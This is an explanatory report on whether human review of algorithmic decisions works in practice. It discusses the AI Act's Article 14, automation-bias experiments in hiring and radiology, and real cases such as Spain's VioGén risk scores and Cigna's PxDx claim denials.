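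A breach of the awareness duty can lead to a substantial fine, but it would be hard to prove. One bad decision does not show automation bias, because the recruiter may have been careless or honestly agreed with the tool. Showing a pattern requires evidence from many decisions, and reproducing the recruiter's working conditions in an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the training materials and the timing of each decision. A bank that keeps its logs for only the minimum six months may delete the timing data before an applicant sues.

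People may also disagree about the correct answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a provider promises that its hiring tool will select applicants from each group at no less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably accept the result, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. If the reviewer does accept it, it is hard to tell whether automation bias was the reason.

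Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR when both companies have met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

### Checklists and planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways auditors could check oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

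Checklists are easy to use, but they can miss what matters most. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. A checklist could have recorded that they had relevant expertise and a sample solution, but they also had less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. These are participants' impressions from four small groups, not measurements of errors caught, but they suggest that an auditor should ask about workload before asking about the stop button.

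Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a capability that regulators cannot observe. They can see that an organisation appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer could overturn a wrong output. Bauer is right that checklists cannot show this, but the general claim is too strong, because an organisation can measure the capability by planting errors, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans.

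Suppose the bank prepares 1,000 test applications, 50 of them with wrong rankings. Its recruiters correct 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%, but they also reverse 4% of the 950 correct rankings. This adds 38 new errors to the 20 they missed, so their review raises the total from 50 to 58. The bank would not see this increase if it measured only the catch rate.

A second group of recruiters could judge the same applications without seeing any ranking. If 80% of them judge a typical planted case correctly, against 60% of those who saw the wrong ranking, the ranking has probably misled people. If both groups score 60%, the cases are hard, and warnings about automation bias will not help much. If someone runs this comparison before the dispute, it would supply some of the evidence that Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will lack.

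Such tests cost money because recruiters must read many applications. Even with 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 72%. If the tool normally gets 2% of cases wrong, planting 50 errors at that rate requires 2,500 applications, which take 208 hours to read at five minutes each. The bank could save time by planting errors at a higher rate, but recruiters who keep finding mistakes may become more alert than usual.

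Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. Planted errors also work best when the mistake is clear, such as a missing degree, and are less suitable for questions of fairness on which experts disagree.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing reviewers if the result is unclear. But a checklist can give a clear but wrong result, for example if it passes a well-trained recruiter who has an impossible caseload. It would be safer to require empirical tests wherever an undetected error could do serious harm, and to rely on checklists alone elsewhere. Small firms could share the cost of testing if a provider tested reviewers from several customers, although each firm would still need to check that its working conditions were similar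 to those in the test.

### Standards and guidance in late 2026

Providers will mostly rely on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in writing these standards as one reason for changing the Act in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

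The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published an English version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, and the public enquiry closed on 7 October. The draft distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, stepping in after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It also has a clause for systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and another on keeping the people who check biometric matches independent of each other.

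The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause goes beyond the wording of Article 14, which mentions only awareness. But both clauses fit on a single page, along with the start of the next topic, which leaves little room for a detailed test method. Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements would change with the evidence. Under such a clause, an auditor could reject a login notice once research had shown that such notices do not work.

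The European Commission's guidance so far covers which systems are high-risk, but not how to oversee them. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and it plans separate guidelines on the requirements themselves. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, the draft makes clear that involving a person does not stop a system from being high-risk. A company therefore cannot avoid the AI Act's requirements by having an employee approve the system's outputs, as a lender might once have hoped to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

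Another loophole, which is harder to close, is that a provider may decide that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. One ground is that the software only compares finished human assessments with earlier ones and is not meant to change them without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may lead people to follow the software anyway. Article 14 would still not apply, because the provider had classified the system on the assumption that human review worked. The provider must register the system and document its assessment, which authorities can request but do not have to approve before the system goes on sale.

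The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a related duty on training. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills to use AI in an informed way. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop it. The stricter duty to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems remains, but it too will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

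Spain's AI authority, AESIA, has issued a non-binding *Human oversight guideline* for organisations that want to prepare for Article 14. No binding EU rule yet sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and a standard that set one would largely determine what "effective" means in practice. The public has limited access to discussion of the standards. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft standard. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November.

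Bauer expects that, until the duties apply, contracts will determine whether buyers get oversight that works. A bank could require its software supplier to run a planted-error test with the bank's own recruiters, and to refund part of the price if the recruiters miss too many errors. The supplier would have good reason to demand a limit on the recruiters' caseload, which Article 26 does not set.

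## Experiments in which professionals receive wrong or biased advice

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, but the hiring and lending experiment that the EDPS describes tested a similar review. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave recruiters and bankers advice from a model that discriminated, warned them about it, and left the choice to them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that this review did not prevent discrimination. Too much trust in the model cannot be the whole reason, because the professionals rejected its advice almost as often as they took it.

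### The Commission's hiring and lending experiment

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers, which stood in for work. Each also decided how much to repay if lent 100 points, which they would turn into 300. They could repay any amount or nothing. On average, applicants solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

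The researchers then trained models to predict who would solve many sums or repay a lot. For both hiring and lending, they built a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality, and a "fair" model, which did not. All the models used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a short questionnaire about motivation. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

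Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. Those with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and one for each characteristic, so a recruiter with the generic model might see a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female". The researchers had told them whether their model minimised the effect of gender and nationality or could lead them to discriminate.

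The choices affected real payments. A recruiter received four points for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved, minus a wage of 100 points, and a banker received whatever one of their chosen borrowers repaid. Every 100 points were worth €4.30. Recruiters earned €6.00 on average and bankers €4.40.

The researchers had expected professionals to follow the fair models more often, but the professionals followed both kinds equally. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As a result, the advice barely improved their choices.

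| | Generic model | Fair model | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers bankers chose | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers the model preferred | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |
| Sums solved by the applicants recruiters chose | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Sums solved by the applicants the model preferred | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

The advice changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair models and became a bias against women with the generic ones, although that reversal appears mainly among male professionals in the more detailed results. The generic models also led professionals to choose fewer Italians. The fair models ignored nationality but did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians.

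### How review failed in both directions

The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, attributes the equal treatment of fair and biased advice to algorithm aversion rather than blind obedience. Professionals overrode the fair models in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences. They also showed selective adherence, following the generic models more often when the recommendations matched their preferences.

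Advice that people mostly disregard can still produce discrimination. Suppose recruiters choose between an equally qualified man and woman 1,000 times, a model recommends the man every time, and the recruiters follow it 55% of the time. They would hire 550 men and 450 women, but an auditor who saw the 45% override rate might conclude that the recruiters were thinking for themselves.

Recruiters who follow advice equally often whether it is right or wrong also lose most of the benefit of good advice. If a model identifies the better applicant in 85 of 100 pairs and recruiters follow it 55% of the time, they choose the better applicant in only 53 or 54 pairs. Warning them about automation bias could lower that number further.

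The experiment also tested whether a fair model could make prejudice more effective, as the economist T. A. Khan had suggested. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, but the recruiter hires a woman only if she is at least 2 points better. If an accurate model reports both figures, the man gets the job. Without the model, the recruiter might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no such effect, since professionals' preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. This is only weakly reassuring, because people who pay little attention to a model's grades cannot use them to discriminate more precisely.

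Asking the professionals whether they had relied on the AI would not have revealed any of this. Those who said they had were no more likely to have followed it, and the two groups rated their models as equally fair. An employer therefore can't learn much about its reviewers from a staff survey. The ratings also suggest that some participants may not have absorbed the warning about discrimination, although the researchers had screened out people who failed questions about the task.

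There are other reasons for caution about applying these results to a real bank or personnel department:

- The professionals' experience was of little use, because hiring someone to add up numbers is not much like ordinary recruitment. Those without AI did no better than if they had chosen applicants at random.
- They saw only the information the model had used, whereas a real recruiter may also have met the applicant.
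- Very little money was at stake. With the generic models, ignoring the advice cost the average banker about 43 cents and the average recruiter about 84 cents.
- Their answers were anonymous, and nobody would later ask them to justify a choice.

The payments also rewarded professionals for choosing productive applicants, not for treating applicants fairly. Following the generic models would have earned them more than following the fair ones, so a professional who corrected the discrimination could expect to lose money. This conflict is partly a flaw of the experiment, but it also reflects how participants approach their work. Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 of them and found that they generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment is good evidence that telling professionals about a model's bias doesn't reliably get them to correct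 it. It is much weaker evidence about reviewers whose job is to find discrimination and who have to answer for missing it.

### Experiments in which people followed the advice

In an American experiment from 2025, people followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview. The participants were recruited online and not selected for hiring experience. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs. The fifth was unqualified. Participants had four minutes for each job, and the researchers simulated the AI's recommendations.

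Without advice, or with balanced advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI recommended only the white candidates for a well-paid job, participants chose a mostly white group about 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, they chose a mostly non-white group about 91% of the time. When the AI had a moderate bias, based on the behaviour of real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's.

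Differences in design probably explain part of the gap between 90% in this experiment and 55% in the Commission's. Here the four qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI did not mean accepting a worse one. Participants also had to choose three people, so they could not divide their choices evenly, and even a slight lean towards the AI's candidates produced a majority of one race. The Commission's professionals had stated which characteristics they valued before they saw any advice, which may have made them more attached to their own criteria.

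Still, the American result is worrying because employers often have to choose between equally good candidates, and a small bias can then decide who gets an interview. Even participants who called the recommendations poor moved towards the candidates the AI favoured.

Radiologists are a harder test because they have years of training in the task itself. In the mammogram study that the EDPS also describes, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

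| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, not with no advice, so the help from correct suggestions may explain some of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

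The same table shows that radiologists also rejected good advice, a less noticed failure. They gave the wrong rating in about one in five cases where the suggestion was right. At the rates in the table, very experienced radiologists would rate 71% of the 40 mammograms correctly and inexperienced ones 62%, compared with 70% for the simulated AI. If the AI had made only two errors in 40 and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the very experienced group would have reached about 80%, against 95% for the AI alone. Most of their errors would then have come from rejecting correct suggestions.

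People also miss what a system fails to flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The unaided comparison makes this clearer evidence that the AI made readers worse on those cases, but the study was small and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

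An often-quoted figure comes from a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), as cited by Bauer. In the study, 40 clinicians looked for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, a main ligament of the knee, on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% were due to automation bias. Because this is a share of the errors made with AI, we cannot tell from it whether the clinicians made more errors overall than they did without AI. Suppose they would make 200 errors in 1,000 scans unaided and 110 with AI, 50 of them from following wrong advice. Automation bias would then account for 45.5% of the errors made with AI, but patients would still be better off with the AI.

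Radiologists who are vulnerable to wrong advice can still do better with AI if the advice is usually good and they can check it, as seems to happen in breast screening. Sánchez also reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two readings. It also reduced the reading workload by 44%, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups.

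### Deciding first, explanations, training and feedback

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the advice. Sánchez proposes this as part of a model of good clinical practice but doesn't present the model as tested. Sánchez wrote the review alone and selected studies for relevance, without trying to include all of them, so other studies may have tested the idea.

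Deciding first could also make algorithm aversion worse. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have held on to their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, though they did not test this. If they are right, deciding first could protect doctors from wrong advice but also lead them to reject some good advice. That would make it a poor fit for the Commission's professionals, who already rejected too much advice.

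The evidence on explanations is mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but note that the effect often depends on the type of explanation. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit, but tested only four radiologists from one institute. The professionals in the Commission's experiment could see how each characteristic affected a grade, but still did not follow the fair models more often than the biased ones. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations helped a little or did harm.

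Sánchez warns that many explanations are approximations produced after the model has made its prediction. They can change when the input changes slightly, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the output is right. Advice that is easy to check seems more promising. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on an image in seconds, whereas checking a fluently argued diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this difference may explain why AI helped in screening trials but not in the GPT-4 trial.

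Training has not made professionals immune to wrong advice either. In another trial in the review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a language model on six cases. For some of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

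A different kind of preparation looked more encouraging in the American hiring experiment. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link, for example, race and social status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% among these participants. The paper itself reports only a trend towards less stereotypical choices, and none of its direct comparisons between the relevant groups was statistically significant. An employer who already uses such tests might give them before CV screening, but shouldn't count on them to correct a biased tool.

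There are good reasons to give professionals feedback on their decisions, but little direct evidence that it helps here. The professionals in the Commission's interviews complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and guidance on when to override, but the experiment tested neither. Dratsch makes similarly untested suggestions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, including showing how probable each output is and making users feel accountable for their decisions.

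Feedback is worth testing because people who see one case at a time can't easily judge a system's overall accuracy. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. No doctor could have worked out those figures from a single shift, but a hospital could collect them and share them with its doctors. It could also plant errors to measure how well reviewers catch them, then tell the reviewers the results.

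Reviewers may also lose the skill that oversight depends on. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, this rate fell to 22.4% in examinations they did without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital would need to have its doctors work regularly without the AI so that they could still correct its mistakes.

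In both hiring experiments, the clearest improvement came from changing the advice. The Commission's fair models removed the gender preference that professionals showed on their own, and balanced recommendations in the American experiment produced balanced choices. This supports Green's view that the main check should come before an agency adopts an algorithm. However, German professionals continued to disfavour Italians even when the model ignored nationality. Leaving out gender and nationality also lowered the measured accuracy of the Commission's lending model from 91.7% to 84.5%, and a real bank would have to decide whether to accept a similar loss.

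## Near-automatic approval by Spanish police and American insurance doctors

Reviewers have approved nearly everything in two systems used for real decisions about police protection and medical bills, whereas the professionals in the Commission's experiment rejected a model's advice almost half the time. Spanish police accept about 95% of the scores from VioGén, a program that estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial prepared by a program called PxDx before signing it.

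### How VioGén scores a case

Spain introduced VioGén in 2007, three years after it passed a law on violence against women. By January 2025 police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which sets the current rules.

When a woman reports an assault, an officer interviews her, checks police records and is supposed to speak to witnesses before filling in a form. The New York Times' 2024 investigation *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* describes a version of the form with 35 yes/no questions, including whether the man used a weapon, whether he has become more aggressive in the last six months, and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The program weights each answer and converts the total into a risk level. It does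 not learn from new cases.

The level determines the minimum protection she gets. Under the current rules, the main measures are these:

| Risk level | Main protection | Next assessment if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safety advice and contact by phone or in person; police ask the man to hand over any licensed guns | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, her work and her children's school | Within 30 days |
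| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements; police ask prosecutors for a tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person until he is no longer an imminent threat | Within 72 hours |

Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but they may not lower it. Elsewhere the same rules describe the officer as making the final decision "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, which overstates the officer's power. Officers who learn that an answer on the form was wrong can still correct it before the report goes to the judge, which could raise or lower the level.

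The one-way rule makes sense for the individual woman, because a level that is too high wastes police time, while one that is too low may leave her unprotected. But police time is scarce, so an unnecessary patrol for one woman can mean a missed patrol for another. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

### What a 95% acceptance rate leaves out

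AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, but officials gave The New York Times about the same number ten years later. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that tried to reconstruct how the system works, concludes from the figure that the algorithm in effect makes the decision.

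That may well be true, but the acceptance rate doesn't prove it. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the same rate was compatible with both helpful and harmful review. To tell which is closer to the truth in Spain, we would need to know how often officers were right to raise a level, and even the ministry would find that hard to work out. If police raise a woman's level and nobody attacks her again, the extra protection may have worked, or she may never have needed it.

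The rate also leaves out much of the officer's influence, because the program calculates the score from answers that depend on the officer's judgment, such as whether the man's behaviour counts as jealous or controlling. A worried officer who answers "yes" when in doubt may get a higher score and accept it, and the statistics will not count this as an override.

Conversely, an officer may accept a score based on very little information. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their apartment near Madrid. According to a police report, she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Neighbours who had heard her scream told The New York Times that police had not interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. An officer who only checked the score against the completed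 form might have found nothing wrong with it.

More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire. Some victims are in shock, and others hold back information because they are afraid or ashamed. The 2004 law called for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors to handle these cases, but AlgorithmWatch reports that Spain created far fewer of them after the 2008 financial crisis.

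Judges are supposed to provide another check. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband had punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

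Her family won a verdict against the state in 2020. Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* discusses what appears to be the same case, in which Spain's National Court ordered the ministry to pay compensation for a wrong risk assessment. The judge's check was weak because the judge relied partly on the score that should have been tested.

### Deaths, repeat attacks and the ministry's defence

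The most quoted evidence against VioGén comes from The New York Times, which collected reports that a judicial agency had published between 2010 and 2022 and found risk levels for 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low risk.

The scores appear to have carried some information, even though 55 of the 98 women killed had been rated below medium. When the newspaper published its investigation, 83% of the 92,000 active cases were in those lower categories, so about 81 of the deaths would be expected there if the scores had carried no information and protection had made no difference. On these numbers, a woman rated medium or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one with a lower rating. The comparison is rough, since it sets 12 years of deaths against the active cases of a single year. Protection may also have saved some of the higher-rated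 women, which would make the scores look less informative than they were.

So the scores carried some information about who was in danger, but placed more than half of these women in the groups that got the least protection. The figure doesn't show how many of the 55 a more careful officer could have identified.

According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported that the man had harmed them again. The true rates are probably higher, because some women don't go back to the police. With repeat harm this common in the "low" group, an officer can put a woman in the correct group and she may still get too little protection. Reviewing individual cases cannot fix this, because the fault lies in the label and in the protection police provide for it.

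The ministry's first defence is that homicide is rare. Of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007, a partner or former partner killed 247 after an assessment, or about 0.03%, and rare events are hard to predict. The ministry added that some of these killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that others involved a different partner. Both are fair reasons not to count every death as a wrong score. But the ministry declined to disclose the 247 women's risk levels, which would have allowed a better analysis than the newspaper's.

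The ministry also points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén and works for the ministry, said there would be more violence without the system. That is plausible, because police used to rely on the individual officer's experience, and a late-night complaint could go to an officer who had very little. But VioGén brought standard protection measures and regular follow-up as well as a score, so we can't tell from the fall how much the score contributed, or how often officers had misjudged cases when they relied on experience alone.

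A 2017 study by López Ossorio's team tested the predictions more directly. AlgorithmWatch reports that the score's AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, was between 0.658 and 0.8. If one picks at random a woman whom the man attacked again and a woman whom he did not, the first has the higher score about 66–80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The prediction is useful, but a reviewer should expect it to be wrong often.

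Independent researchers have had little chance to check these results. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues write in *Policía predictiva* that the scarce data suggest VioGén reduces repeat violence, but that outsiders cannot obtain enough information to find its faults. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit from 2018 onwards, but the ministry did not accept.

### What VioGén-2 changes

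The ministry replaced the system with VioGén-2, under rules that took effect on 30 June 2025. The rules abolish the negligible level, officially called "not appreciated", and keep the four levels in the table above. The ministry acknowledged that the label did not fit the serious attacks that sometimes followed it.

Police must now tell each woman her risk level and the main danger signs in her case, and record that they have done so. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed had known their score. An officer who cannot provide the protection a level requires must inform superiors and record the shortfall.

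The system also warns judges and prosecutors about cases that could turn lethal and about children at risk, and recommends further assessment. An earlier version introduced these warnings in 2019, along with a separate homicide risk calculation that could automatically raise a woman's risk level. López Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled after the 2019 changes. As in the hiring experiments, changing the algorithm's output clearly affected what the reviewers approved.

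The new rules do less to improve the review. Officers can still raise a level but not lower it, and the paragraphs that allow this don't require them to explain why they accept one. Eticas recommends that officers justify every score in writing. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, told The New York Times that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. Either change would record the officer's judgment, which an acceptance rate does not, although overworked officers might soon write the same sentence in every file.

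Spain's Ministry of the Interior has a board that meets regularly to evaluate fatal cases, according to its *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*. The board can learn from the worst failures, but to find out whether officers review well, it would also need to look at cases where they raised the risk level and cases where they rightly left it unchanged.

### How PxDx turned down claims

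PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a much simpler program than VioGén. Cigna listed certain tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. If a doctor bills for a listed test or treatment and the patient's diagnosis is not approved for it, the program marks the claim for denial. A medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, then signs the denial.

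In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published internal Cigna records showing that its doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

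At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and would not be efficient.

Cigna wanted the program because it saved money. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with review by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost about the same, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it did so after its staff estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

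Some of these denials were surely justified, since doctors do order unnecessary tests. But a list cannot account for a patient's circumstances. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. The $350 blood test confirmed it, yet Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

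Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to one of its documents. PBS News Hour reported from federal data that patients across a wider group of insurers appealed about 0.2% of 49 million denials in 2021. A medical director who signs wrong denials will therefore rarely hear about them, and a low number of successful appeals is a poor guide to how many denials were right.

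Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. That is true of the treatment under review, but a patient who has to pay $350 for one test may skip the next. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The number of claims PxDx approves is also not public, so nobody outside the company can calculate an override rate.

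### What the law asked of the doctors

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Under California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues may deny a request for care as not medically necessary. This provision does not specify what the reviewer must read. California's insurance regulations go further and require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and Maryland's law on employers' group plans requires the insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible in each case.

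Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had complied because its medical directors, who are doctors, approve or deny the claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the court held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It applied the same reasoning to the California statute, and added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot oversee the algorithm.

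This is a strong statement against nominal oversight, but the court did not find that Cigna broke the law. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and the 1.2-second figure came from ProPublica's reporting. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using the process to help pay for common, cheap tests and to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

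The court also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Cigna presented evidence that it sends a special letter with every PxDx denial and that none of the three had received one, and they had no evidence to the contrary. It is hard for patients to challenge a nominal review if they cannot tell whether their claim received one.

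A fourth plaintiff left in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) later that month, the parties proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may establish how its doctors worked.

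The same documents will be used in a parallel case in Connecticut. Cigna asked the court there to dismiss that case, arguing that it relied on a "misleading" article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The plaintiff in a third, nearly identical suit withdrew it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

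### California's SB 1120

California has since tried to ensure that doctors actually make the decisions they sign. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an AI system, algorithm or other software tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

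Whether PxDx counts as an "algorithm" would matter less under these rules, because they also cover other software tools. A doctor who saw only a batch of mismatched codes could not have considered any patient's medical history. An inspector could check computer logs to see whether the doctor opened a patient's file, but the logs would not show whether the doctor read it, and SB 1120 sets no minimum review time.

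The law could still help patients by making denials more expensive, since an insurer saves money by paying for a test that costs less than a proper review. This would work best for the cheap procedures on the PxDx list and do little for patients who need a $50,000 operation. The law's reach is also limited because ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides many state rules for plans that employers fund themselves.

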